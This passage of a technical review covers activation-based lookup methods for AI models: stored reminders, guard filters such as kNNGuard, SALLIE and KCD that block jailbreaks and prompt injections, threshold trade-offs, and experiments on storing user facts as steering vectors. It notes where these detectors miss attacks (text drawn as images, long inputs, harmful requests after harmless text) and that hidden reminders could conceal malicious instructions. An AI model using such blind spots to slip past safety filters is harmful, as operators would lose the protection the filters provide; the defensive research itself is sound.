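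The advantage was clearer when instructions changed during a conversation. Liu and colleagues had models switch to a new style partway through and measured how much better their replies fitted the new style than the old one. On Qwen3-30B, the score was 0.82 with stored reminders, 0.53 with a fixed vector and 0.44 with a prompt. Replacing a stored reminder removes the old instruction completely, whereas an old prompt stays in the transcript. However, replies were judged to be of lower quality with stored reminders (7.75) than with prompting (8.54). On Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed vector followed the change slightly better than the reminder did.

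The researchers attached the right reminder for each task, so these tests didn't involve choosing among many stored examples. Attention determined only how much each token drew on that reminder. A pharmacy with separate reminders for refunds, deliveries and doses would still have to test whether the right one gets the largest share of attention.

A reminder is easier to inspect than a learned vector like those in GRACE, provided the operator keeps the reminder's text. But someone who sees only the conversation can't tell that a reminder is present. Liu and colleagues warn that others could use the method to covertly change a model's behaviour or hide malicious instructions, and they recommend disclosure, access controls and audit logs.

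## Benchmark tests of lookup that decides what to block

A system that only decides whether to block a request makes one decision per message, so its mistakes are easy to count. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of forbidden requests that it lets through. Many studies combine the two kinds of error in an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

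where $TP$ is the number of forbidden requests blocked, $FP$ the number of harmless requests blocked and $FN$ the number of forbidden requests let through. Others report AUROC, the probability that a random forbidden request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The tests include off-topic requests, openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections. Jailbreaks try to get around a model's safety training, while prompt injections try to override an application's instructions, sometimes from inside a document or an image.

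### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues released in July 2026, needs only 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. The program normally puts an instruction before each prompt that asks the model to classify it for the domain in question. It then runs the model once and records the last token's activation at nine evenly spaced layers. Ronchetti, who later tested the method independently, sets out the calculation.

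At each layer $\ell$, the program standardises a new prompt's activation with the store's average and standard deviation and scales it to length one, as it did with the stored activations. It then finds the 13 nearest entries by cosine distance. Their votes, weighted by inverse distance, give a score $s_\ell$ between 0 (allowed) and 1 (rejected).

Layers that separate the two classes better get more weight. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average standardised activations of the allowed and rejected entries, the separation and the weight are

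$$J_\ell = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2}{W_\ell}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{J_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{J_m}},$$

where $W_\ell$ measures how widely the entries scatter around their own class average. The score from activations is the sum of $\alpha_\ell s_\ell$ over the nine layers. With equal numbers of allowed and rejected entries, $J_\ell$ works out to $2r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of the variance that the labels account for. A layer with $r = 30\%$ therefore gets only 1.9 times the weight of a layer with $r = 10\%$. Unless one layer separates the classes extremely well, all nine contribute.

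A second vote uses sentence embeddings, vectors from a small separate model that represent the general meaning of a text. The program treats each score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If one score's confidence is more than 0.1 higher than the other's, the program uses only that score. Otherwise it averages the two, weighted by confidence. For example, scores of 0.70 from activations and 0.35 from embeddings have confidences of 0.20 and 0.15, so their weighted average is 0.55.

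Confidence here measures only how much the neighbours agree. If a customer words a dosage question like a refund request, all 13 neighbours in the embedding vote might be refund questions. That vote would score 0 with the maximum confidence of 0.5 and would override an activation score of 0.70.

The instruction before each prompt asks the model to classify it, so the neighbours found by the lookup may partly reflect a judgment the model is already forming. The instruction also means that kNNGuard needs a separate pass through the model, because the model would have different instructions when replying to the customer. The instruction is optional, but leaving it out may make the classes harder to separate.

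### kNNGuard's accuracy and speed

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard on six domains: instructions for writing code, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table compares kNNGuard with two trained guard models from Nvidia. The error column is the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

| System | Average F1 | Errors | Time per prompt |
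|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (safety domains only) | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

kNNGuard's F1 varied widely between domains. It was 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, with false-positive rates of at most 0.9%. If 87.4% is a plain average of the six domains, the other three averaged only about 77%, slightly below Safety Guard's 79.2%. If both figures cover the same domains, kNNGuard's clear advantage on safety and security may be speed. Abdelfattah and colleagues emphasise that kNNGuard balanced the two kinds of error more consistently in these domains, while other guards did well on one and badly on the other.

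The medical result is less relevant to the pharmacy chain than it looks, because in the topical domains a guard only decides whether a prompt is about a given subject. Telling dosage questions from refund questions is probably harder.

Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on short prompts from Aegis 2.0, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. It reached an AUROC of 0.810 with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 with Gemma-4-E4B. With activations alone it reached 0.777 and 0.706, so adding the embedding vote helped a little. At an AUROC of 0.746, a randomly chosen harmless prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one about a quarter of the time.

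Another of his tests, detecting whether an answer contradicted or went beyond a passage of text, shows the advantage of using activations more clearly. On short inputs, activations reached an AUROC of 0.995 with Qwen and 0.992 with Gemma, while sentence embeddings were near chance, at 0.51 to 0.52. Supported and unsupported answers are about the same subject, so general similarity of meaning can't separate them. But both models did far worse on long inputs.

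There is less evidence on how much the classifying instruction contributes. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that activations recorded with an instruction separated safe from unsafe prompts better than sentence embeddings did, by up to 89% on the silhouette score. This score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The comparison both changes the type of vector and adds the instruction, so it can't isolate either effect.

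### SALLIE: a store of 65,000 examples

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tests a similar method on models that accept both text and images. Its store holds about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, many more than kNNGuard's. It uses no classifying instruction or embedding vote. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the input's 3 to 11 nearest neighbours and calculates the share that are malicious, without weighting them by distance. It then averages these shares across the layers and blocks the input if the average reaches a threshold.

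The best layers differed between models and types of input. For Gemma-3, which has 34 layers, tuning selected the first half for text and the second half for images. For Phi-3.5, which has 32, it selected the first half for text and layers 8 to 15 for images. An operator therefore can't safely copy a layer range from one model to another. Averaging activations over all tokens, instead of using the last token's, caused more than 80% of harmless texts to be blocked on both models.

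The main comparison was with K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), which also looks up neighbours among activations. Both methods used the same models and collection of examples. For both, Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that blocked at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set. The table gives error rates on new inputs, in percent. The last row shows results for a separate language model that read each input and judged whether it was an attack.

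| Method | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Harmless texts blocked | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 39 | 32 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| KCD, Phi-3.5 | 17 | 0 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 20 | 25 | 6 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
| KCD, Gemma-3 | 31 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 7 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 23 | 0.2 |

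On text, the judge, GPT-4.1-Mini, was much better than either lookup method, even though it is a small model from 2025. A judge takes longer because it has to generate an answer, but an operator who can accept the delay has little reason to prefer these stores for text. On images, lookup with Phi-3.5 caught many attacks that the judge missed.

The averages hide some complete failures. With Gemma-3, SALLIE missed 1% of the image injections from one benchmark but all 140 from another, which consisted of malicious text drawn as an image. With Phi-3.5, it caught all 140. With SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model, it missed 76% of text injections and every image jailbreak.

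### K-nearest Contrastive Detection

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced KCD in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. To keep differences in topic from affecting their choice of layer, they used pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, such as a question about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. They looked for the layers that best separated the harmless prompts from the malicious ones.

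KCD doesn't search the raw activations. It first trains a small network to convert each one into 256 numbers, keeping examples from the same data set together and moving harmless and malicious examples apart. It scales the result to length one and computes

$$s = d^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)} - d^{\text{malicious}}_{(50)},$$

where $d_{(50)}$ is the distance to the 50th nearest entry of that class. If the 50th harmless entry is at distance 0.9 and the 50th malicious one at 0.6, the score is 0.3, which points to an attack. Using the 50th entry instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a few odd or mislabelled examples.

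The subtraction also helps with unfamiliar requests. A detector that stores only harmless examples may flag anything far from them as an attack. One such system, JailDAM, had an AUROC of 0.91 in its original test but 0.71 after Hua and colleagues added harmless inputs from new domains, such as questions about medical scans. With KCD, if a customer's question about parking is far from both classes, the two distances largely cancel out.

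In the main test, half of the inputs were harmless, and the attacks included a type missing from the training data. Using the best of the three layers reported, KCD detected 94.1% of attacks on LLaVA and blocked 10.1% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, the best layer detected 96.1% of attacks and blocked 17.8% of harmless inputs. These figures are averages over 20 runs. On LLaVA, the share of harmless inputs blocked had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points and was as low as 1.7% in one run. The researchers attribute the variation to training about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples. Azov and colleagues' results also varied with the random starting point.

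KCD failed to detect attacks spread over several turns of conversation until Hua and colleagues added examples of them to the training data. Adding just 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection. This is encouraging because it suggests that operators could update KCD with few examples, but they may also have to retrain its network, which SALLIE and kNNGuard don't require.

KCD reads activations that the model already computes when processing the request, so it adds only about 4% to the processing time. Most of the added time comes from the small network rather than the search.

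### What the threshold trades

Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden requests but also more harmless ones, so an operator who doesn't change the store must choose which error to reduce. This choice matters even when overall accuracy is similar. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE and KCD got 87.5% and 87.1% of decisions right when the two error rates on all inputs were weighted equally, but SALLIE blocked 0.5% of harmless texts and KCD blocked 32%.

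Suppose the pharmacy chain gets 10,000 messages a day, including 200 requests for medical advice, and each method has the same error rates as it had on text jailbreaks. SALLIE would miss 78 of the medical requests and refuse 49 other messages, while KCD would miss 34 and refuse 3,136.

F1 can hide this difference because it depends on how common forbidden requests are. On the text test, where attacks outnumbered harmless inputs, KCD's F1 was 0.88 and SALLIE's was 0.79. With the pharmacy's mix of messages, KCD's would be 0.09 and SALLIE's 0.66. F1 scores from balanced benchmarks are therefore a poor guide for a service where most requests are harmless.

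The mix also changes what a score means. In a store with equal numbers of medical and allowed entries, a vote of 0.95 gives odds of 19 to 1. But medical questions make up 2% of the pharmacy's messages, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 49, so the message has about a 28% chance of being medical, assuming the entries represent each class well. Blocking it may still be right, depending on how much worse a missed medical question is than a needless refusal. If it is 20 times as bad, the chain should block any message with a chance above 1 in 21, or a vote above about 0.71.

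The threshold also has to work on new messages. Azov and colleagues aimed to block no more than 0.1% of harmless inputs, but on new inputs SALLIE blocked 0.5% of harmless texts with Phi-3.5, 6% with Gemma-3, and 11% of harmless images with Phi-3.5. Setting a threshold for a 0.1% error rate takes thousands of ordinary messages. A filter that blocks none of 460 harmless inputs could still have a true error rate of up to 0.8%, so kNNGuard's 50 allowed prompts are far too few to set such a threshold.

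Still, resetting the threshold alone can help a great deal. Azov and colleagues kept neighbour and layer settings chosen on other models and adjusted only the threshold for Gemma-4, which raised SALLIE's F1 from 0.62 to 0.79 for text and from 0.68 to 0.98 for images. For images on Phi-3.5, tuning every setting gave a lower F1 (0.96) than adjusting only the threshold (0.99).

The filter in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) controls the opposite error, missed harmful prompts. It stores only harmful prompts, on the grounds that they form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary widely. It compares prompts by the probabilities that the model gives to selected words at the start of its reply, rather than by activations. It treats a prompt as harmful if the average distance to its nearest stored entries is small enough. The operator sets the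 threshold so that a chosen share of the stored prompts, say 95%, falls within it. The filter should then miss about 5% of new harmful prompts of the same kind, but the store has no harmless prompts from which to estimate how many harmless requests it will block.

### Do neighbours beat a linear classifier?

An operator who has recorded and labelled activations could also use them to train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates. The classifier runs faster than a search and takes up almost no space. If it is equally accurate, the only reasons to keep the stored entries are to inspect and update them.

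The closest thing to a direct test is in the SALLIE study, which included PIShield, a logistic regression on the last token's activation at one layer. PIShield missed 3% of text jailbreaks and no text injections, but it blocked every harmless text. This is little evidence about linear classifiers in general, because Azov and colleagues chose PIShield's layer by fitting classifiers to a validation set in which about 98% of the harmless texts were multiple-choice exam questions, while the harmless texts in the test came from other sources, including hotel reviews. SALLIE's store held 10,000 harmless texts from the same benchmark as the harmless test texts, though from separate subsets. A fair comparison would train the classifier on the entries in SALLIE's store.

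Hua and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They tested KCD against a version that replaced the neighbours with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution fitted to each data set and used the same type of learned 256-number vectors. The Gaussian version had the higher AUROC at all six reported layers, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. KCD had the lower false-positive rate at all six, but it also missed more attacks at five of them. Its lower false-positive rate is therefore probably due more to where the threshold fell than to better detection. For this task, a summary of each data set worked at least as well as the individual examples.

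Evidence on simpler summaries is mixed. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) represents classes by prototypes, which are typical vectors computed at several layers. It reports matching the accuracy of dedicated guard models with as few as 1,000 examples. But EEG-Defender, another prototype method, missed 82% of text jailbreaks and blocked 77% of harmless texts in Azov and colleagues' tests. Its averages came from the validation set with all the exam questions, so the errors may be due to unsuitable examples rather than averaging.

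With a store as small as kNNGuard's, the choice may matter less than it seems. A linear classifier with 2,560 weights can fit almost any labelling of 100 examples perfectly, so it needs a strong penalty on large weights to work on new messages. As the penalty grows, the direction the classifier learns approaches the difference between the two class averages, so it works much like comparing a message with two prototypes.

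Nearest-neighbour lookup should do better than a linear classifier when a class consists of separate groups with the other class in between. For example, the activations of refund questions might lie between those of dosage questions and those of questions about rashes. A lookup could then separate medical from allowed messages, but no single linear boundary could. It is uncertain how often this happens, because activations have thousands of dimensions and some direction may well separate both medical groups from the refund questions. The pharmacy could find out with little extra work by training a linear classifier on its store and comparing the two methods on new messages, with both thresholds set to refuse the same share of harmless ones.

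## Controlled experiments on what a stored activation can carry

A store that steers the model uses activations to recognise requests, as a blocking store does, and also to carry content from one conversation to another. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant in March that she is vegetarian and that her daughter is called Ines. Could the operator save how those sentences changed the model's activations, delete the text, and have the assistant use both facts in June?

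In Neural Procedural Memory, Zhao and colleagues stored skills as steering vectors and kept facts about the user as text. They assumed, without testing it, that such facts do not belong in activations. Jumle tested this assumption in October 2026.

### Writing and replaying a memory

Jumle starts with a sentence such as "I can't stand jazz music" and three ordinary follow-up messages, for example one asking for new music to discover. He runs the model on each follow-up twice, once after the sentence and once after a reference, which can be a different sentence or nothing at all. The value he stores, called a shift, is the average difference between the two runs over the follow-up's tokens:

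$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t\,(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}}).$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to one and are larger where the model, without the sentence, was less certain of the next token.

The key is the average activation over the follow-up's tokens in a run without the sentence, corrected to shrink the components that all texts share. It therefore represents the situation but not the sentence, so a later request for music should match it even if nobody mentions jazz.

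The store is a matrix $M$ instead of a list. To write a shift $\Delta$ under a key $k$ of length one, Jumle updates it by

$$M \leftarrow M + (\Delta - Mk)\,k^{\top}.$$

Looking up $k$ immediately afterwards returns exactly $\Delta$. If the matrix holds only this shift, a query $q$ of length one returns $(k \cdot q)\,\Delta$, so a query with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to $k$ returns 70% of the shift. If the matrix holds several shifts, the query returns a blend of them, though the gate still depends only on the best-matching key. Jumle gave every item its own matrix, so his results don't show how unrelated memories interfere.

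In the later conversation, a first pass through the model computes the query $q$ and the gate $g$, which is 0 or 1. A second pass then changes the activation $h$ at each of three late layers to $h + \alpha g M q$. Using two passes prevents the added shift from changing its own gate.

### Items, controls and judges

The study covered 41 items: 15 broad preferences, such as being vegetarian or rising early; 8 dislikes; 6 specific preferences or circumstances, such as a favourite genre or home country; and 12 facts, such as a dog's name. Jumle tested two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, and compared each memory with no memory and with the original sentence in the prompt. He also ran four controls: a random vector of the same length, another item's shift, a shift written from a neutral sentence, and the correct shift without a gate. He pre-registered the claims and the rules for judging them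 before any run.

Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models under test, also judged the replies. Jumle later had four other models, three of them from other families, relabel all 34,200 replies. He excluded one, Llama-3.1-8B, because 48% of the replies it labeled as using a fact did not contain the fact's word. His registered plan included a human audit of the judge, but he did not carry it out.

The gate worked well on unrelated prompts. At α = 2, about 98% of replies to 50 such prompts were identical, token for token, to those generated without a memory. Without the gate, only 6% were identical on the smaller model and 10% on the larger one. The gate's success is partly by design, since the threshold rules out about 95% of matches with ordinary prompts. A harder test would use near misses, such as a refund question about tablets when the memory concerns doses.

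### Facts come back as a word

The memory rarely conveyed facts in usable form. Jumle used prompts that need a fact without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister, and counted coherent replies that used the fact correctly. With the fact in the prompt, 96% of the smaller model's replies and 98% of the larger model's met this standard. With the memory instead, the best results at any strength were 15% and 12%, respectively.

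Raising the strength made the models output the word more often but not use it. At α = 2, more than 85% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, usually repeating it in a loop. Asked for the dog's name, a model would typically write "I" and then repeat "Pepper". At lower strengths it usually answered that it didn't know. The memory also failed to support simple inferences. On yes/no questions such as whether the dog is called Max, accuracy was 50% without a memory, 94% with the fact in the prompt, and never above 50% with the memory.

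To see what the shifts contained, Jumle passed them through the model's output layer. The fact's word ranked in the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network. Halfway through the network, its median rank was about 70,000 out of 248,000. The shift seems to encode the instruction to say "Pepper" rather than the information that the dog is called Pepper.

### A fixed average

Jumle's explanation is that attention goes back to a sentence in the prompt for every new token, so the sentence's effect depends on the question. One can write this effect as

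$$E(\text{question}) = c + r(\text{question}),$$

where $c$ is the same for every question and $r$ averages out to zero. A stored shift is a fixed average, so it keeps $c$ and loses $r$. Being vegetarian changes the answers to most food questions in a similar way, so $c$ is substantial. A dog's name matters only where a reply needs that name, and averaging leaves little more than a push towards the word.

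A later experiment on two small models supports this account. Jumle ran the same question twice, once with a dog called Pepper and once with a dog called Rocky, and copied activations from the first run into the second. Copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. Copying them at the name switched the model's preference completely from Rocky to Pepper, except in the last layers. The model was therefore retrieving the name from where the user had stated it. The test used only seven facts, and Jumle describes the account as an interpretation, not a proof.

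The account limits what a system can do by adding the same vector at every token, but a single vector can still hold specific content. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) compressed an instruction into one vector, a weighted sum of its activations at a middle layer. They then replaced one placeholder token's activation at an early layer with this vector. On tasks such as naming a country's capital, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85% with the vector, 87% with the written instruction and 34% with neither. They also compressed science questions and gave the model only the vector and the answer options. It chose correctly 77% of the time, so the vector must have held much of the question.

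Ardoin and colleagues trained a small network to choose the weights, which Jumle's method doesn't do. But on the capitals task, weights chosen by hand also reached 85%, so the vector's position may matter more than the training. Attention in all later layers can use a vector at one early position, and can take different information from it for different questions. Liu and colleagues' stored reminders have the same advantage. But compression was unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of task, where accuracy was 63% with the vector and 95% with the written instruction.

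### Broad preferences

Jumle's account predicts that broad preferences should survive averaging, and they did, but only weakly. The judge gave a coherent reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user's preference, −1 if they went against it and 0 if they did neither. Incoherent replies also scored 0. At α = 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one. Putting the preference in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81.

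At α = 2, the judge rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent, and the remaining gain was no longer statistically clear. Jumle had registered the claim that the memory would help at both strengths and clearly beat every control, but it failed on both models.

Whether the claim fails depends partly on the judge. The original judge was the strictest about coherence. Under a majority vote of the three judges from other model families, the gains at α = 2 were 0.36 and 0.28, and the claim held. This vote is weak support for the claim, because the claim failed under each of the three judges separately, and one of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which Jumle had excluded as unreliable.

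The effect also varied between items. It was strong for vegetarianism, veganism and early rising, and absent for celiac disease and lactose intolerance, where a bad recommendation could make someone ill. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) likewise found in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* that steering towards writing preferences worked much better for some traits than for others. When they combined several vectors, each trait became markedly weaker. A customer with five stored preferences might therefore get less benefit from each than these single-item tests suggest.

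### How a dislike becomes a like

Jumle's most useful result for anyone building a store concerns what to subtract as a reference when writing a shift. For each dislike, he compared subtracting the opposite statement, the average over eight similar statements about other things, and nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of reference matters. Suppose that mentioning jazz raises the model's tendency to recommend it by 3, expressing dislike of any music lowers that tendency by 1, and expressing a liking for jazz raises it by 1. "I can't stand jazz music" then has a net effect of +2, and a statement from a jazz fan has an effect of +4. A statement that the user can't stand rock has an effect of −1, because it expresses dislike without mentioning jazz. The table shows what each reference leaves in the shift, along with the average change Jumle measured in replies over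 all dislikes.

| Reference subtracted | Effect on jazz in the example | Measured change, 2B model | Measured change, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0.23 away from the disliked thing | 0.25 away |
| Average of dislikes of other things | 2 − (−1) = +3 | 0.38 towards it | 0.37 towards |
| Nothing | +2 | 0.25 towards it | 0.31 towards |

Subtracting the opposite preference cancels the topic and leaves the attitude. The other two references leave the topic in place, and its effect outweighs that of the attitude. For example, after a user said they couldn't stand jazz, the 9B model with the averaged reference suggested cooking to Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker. For preferences stated positively, topic and attitude affect the output in the same direction, so all three references steered the model correctly.

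Jumle had registered this prediction, and it held on both models under the original judge and two of the others. However, the result rests on only seven dislikes for the smaller model and eight for the larger one. The evidence is also stronger for the reversal than for the remedy. Every item moved the wrong way with the averaged reference, whereas the confidence intervals for subtracting the opposite start near zero, running from 0.05 to 0.44 and from 0.02 to 0.50.

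*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) draws the same distinction for steering in general, between comparing an attribute with its opposite and comparing it with its absence. If the pharmacy stored the effect of "Never suggest a dose" without subtracting anything, the shift might make the model more likely to suggest one. Subtracting the effect of an instruction to suggest doses would be safer. DSEM's pairs of rude and polite sentences already provide this kind of contrast.

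Jumle attributes the reversal to weak encoding of negation, and current models do often mishandle negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added "not" or a similar word to questions that models had answered correctly. The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example naming Madrid when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of Spain. The rate was 47% for Qwen3.5-9B and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

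However, weak encoding may be only part of the explanation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) found that adding a negation shifted six open models towards the correct answer in at least 95% of cases. The models still preferred the correct answer on only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, because attention in later layers promoted the negated concept. Disabling that attention raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. Jumle recorded his shifts in late layers, which may be why the topic dominated them, but nobody has tested this.

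Jumle suggests storing the topic and its sign separately. Yoon and colleagues' results make this plausible, because "not" changed activations in much the same direction regardless of the question. Jumle reports that the approach works when the sign is known, but detecting the sign automatically remains unsolved.

### TASK memory: facts in text, steering for their use

Even if facts belong in text, steering might help the model use that text properly. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, November 2026), from a different group than Neural Procedural Memory, describes a system built on this idea. The system addresses two errors that occur even when the correct note is in the prompt. The model may ignore the note and repeat what it learned in training, or it may apply the note to the wrong thing. For example, a note that the Mill Street branch now closes at six shouldn't change the answer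 about another branch.

Each memory consists of a text note, two steering vectors and an address, which recognises questions about the note's subject. The address uses a vector $k_t$ that the model computes for each token in an early layer. It gives the question the score

$$r = \max_t\, \hat{u} \cdot k_t,$$

where $\hat{u}$ comes from the subject's own $k$, with less weight on directions common in ordinary text, scaled so that the stored subject scores 1. The threshold lies midway between the lowest score on texts about the subject and the highest score on similar texts about other subjects. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the gate $g$ opens at 0.6. The system then steers the reply by

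$$h' = h + g\,v^{+} + (1-g)\,v^{-}.$$

The vector $v^{+}$ makes the model use the note, and $v^{-}$ makes it ignore the note. Unlike Jumle's shifts, these vectors are trained, which takes about 25 seconds per memory. Training adjusts $v^{+}$ until the model gives the note's answer, and adjusts $v^{-}$ until the model answers questions about other subjects as it would without the note.

The main test used 300 false statements from the CounterFact benchmark, so that the note contradicted what the model had learned. The note was always in the prompt, including for questions about other subjects. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. "Misapplied" is the share of questions about other subjects that the model answered with the note's content. "Other answers kept" is the share of questions about other subjects that the model answered correctly without the note and still answered correctly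 with it.

| System | Note adopted on reworded questions | Other answers kept | Misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note or steering | 1.8 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Note only | 88.2 | 67.8 | 39.2 |
| Note and one vector towards using notes, always on | 88.2 | 60.9 | 43.5 |
| Note and random vector | 88.3 | 69.1 | 38.8 |
| Note and another memory's vectors | 91.5 | 78.3 | 12.8 |
| Steering only | 1.7 | 83.9 | 1.5 |
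| Note and steering | 96.7 | 81.7 | 7.5 |

Gated steering reduced both errors, whereas the vector that always steered towards the note made misapplication worse. Despite the fall from 39.2% to 7.5%, the full system still damaged 18% of the answers that had been correct without the note. Steering without a note damaged 16%, so the vectors themselves may cause most of the remaining harm.

The 1.7% for steering alone shows that the improvement came from better use of the text. It is weaker evidence about whether vectors can hold facts, because Zhao, Pu and colleagues trained these vectors only with the note present, not to hold its content. Jumle's experiment tests more directly whether they can.

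The gate matters even more when the system has to choose among many notes. With a library of 300, retrieving notes by shared words preserved 64.9% of the other answers. Showing a retrieved note only if its address matched the question raised this to 96.9% without steering. Adding steering then raised adoption of the right notes from 82.2% to 89.3%. An operator with a text store could therefore prevent most misapplication by checking each note's address against the question before adding the note to the prompt.

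The study also compared TASK with other ways of making models use the same note, on five models and two benchmarks. TASK beat each of the three most similar steering methods, including CAST, in nine of the ten model-benchmark combinations. The exception was Gemma-3-27B on zsRE, a set of factual questions. There, TASK scored 4.6 points below the note alone, though the difference was not statistically significant, and adding worked examples to the prompt did significantly better than TASK. On CounterFact, TASK's gain over the note alone ranged from 2.2 points for Qwen3-14B, which already used notes well, to 43.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

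The address was much less useful in ordinary conversation, because people often don't name the subject. On 128 questions about past chats, using text notes that passed the address check produced 39 correct answers, compared with 96 for retrieval by shared words. Zhao, Pu and colleagues then switched to an address based on questions the model wrote about each fact. On another set of conversations, this system answered 34% of questions correctly, compared with 31% for notes retrieved by shared words and 60% with the whole conversation in the prompt.

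Wrongly closing the gate can also reduce accuracy on questions that require combining facts, because such a question may not name the subject of a note needed to answer it. The system then applied $v^{-}$ and suppressed the note, which lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 62.2%. TASK also includes an optional temporary change to the model's weights, which helped with these questions but not with single facts.

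### Rules, dispositions and facts

Together, the two studies make a good case for keeping facts in text. The pharmacy's return period and a customer's allergy belong in notes.

Vectors are better suited to dispositions, meaning tendencies that apply in much the same way to many questions. TASK's own vectors mostly encode one such disposition, a general tendency to follow or disregard a note, and the gate supplies what is specific to each memory. Zhao, Pu and colleagues replaced each memory's vector with the average over all 300 memories but kept each memory's own gate. On a combined score for adopting notes and preserving other answers, the average vector reached 0.909 and the individual vectors 0.919, a difference too small to be statistically clear, as the fixed-average account would predict.

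Neither study tested a conditional rule like the pharmacy's, but work on task vectors suggests why one vector may not be enough. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt with worked examples and used in place of those examples in a new prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-7B could use a task vector to change lowercase letters to uppercase (91% correct) or uppercase to lowercase (99%). When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, accuracy fell to 55%, though the model scored 100% when the prompt included examples.

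Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector acts like a single example, which in a simplified transformer can produce only a mapping of the form $W = ab^{\top}$. Every output of such a mapping is a multiple of $a$. If it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both are multiples of $a$, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $y = cx = c^2y$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the mapping can only copy such inputs or reverse their sign. This fits the two exceptions, copying letters and finding antonyms, which had accuracies of 98% and 73%.

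A rule that says "answer refund questions but refer dosage questions" also requires different behaviour for different inputs. It is safer to put the condition in the gate, let the vector carry only the tendency to refer, and supply the pharmacist's telephone number as text. TASK's address would be a poor gate because it matches a named subject, and a customer can name the same tablets when asking about a refund or a dose. A gate like Jumle's, which matches the situation, is closer to what the pharmacy needs, but he tested it for false matches only on unrelated prompts.

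## Tests on inputs unlike the stored examples

Most of the tests above used new inputs that resembled the stored ones in length and format. In deployment, a customer may paste a long email exchange into the chat, ask about something the stored examples don't cover, or write after the operator has replaced the model. In theory, lookup should lose accuracy where stored examples are sparse. Several experiments from 2026 measure this loss and test remedies.

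### kNNGuard on long inputs

kNNGuard decides by a vote among 100 stored prompts. In November 2026, Ronchetti filled its store with prompts of at most 256 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 6,459 tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the vote based on activations, averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. The second task is to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that a given passage doesn't support.

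| Task | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Hallucinations | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |

On inputs over 1,000 tokens, the vote was barely better than chance at either task. For harmful content, kNNGuard's second vote, based on sentence embeddings, made up for much of this, and the complete system's average AUROC fell only from 0.778 to 0.721. The embedding model reads only the first 256 tokens, so it always compares short texts, and the harmful topic of these prompts was usually apparent from the start. The embedding model would miss a harmful request that came after a page of harmless text.

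Ronchetti gives three causes: a mismatch in length between the store and the inputs, truncation, and dilution.

He measured the mismatch by comparing the average activation of supported answers in the store with that of new supported answers. With Qwen, the cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.84 for short inputs and 0.26 for long ones. With Gemma, the similarities were 0.91 and 0.25. The average distance from an input to its 13 nearest entries rose from 0.706 to 0.869 with Qwen and from 0.676 to 0.842 with Gemma.

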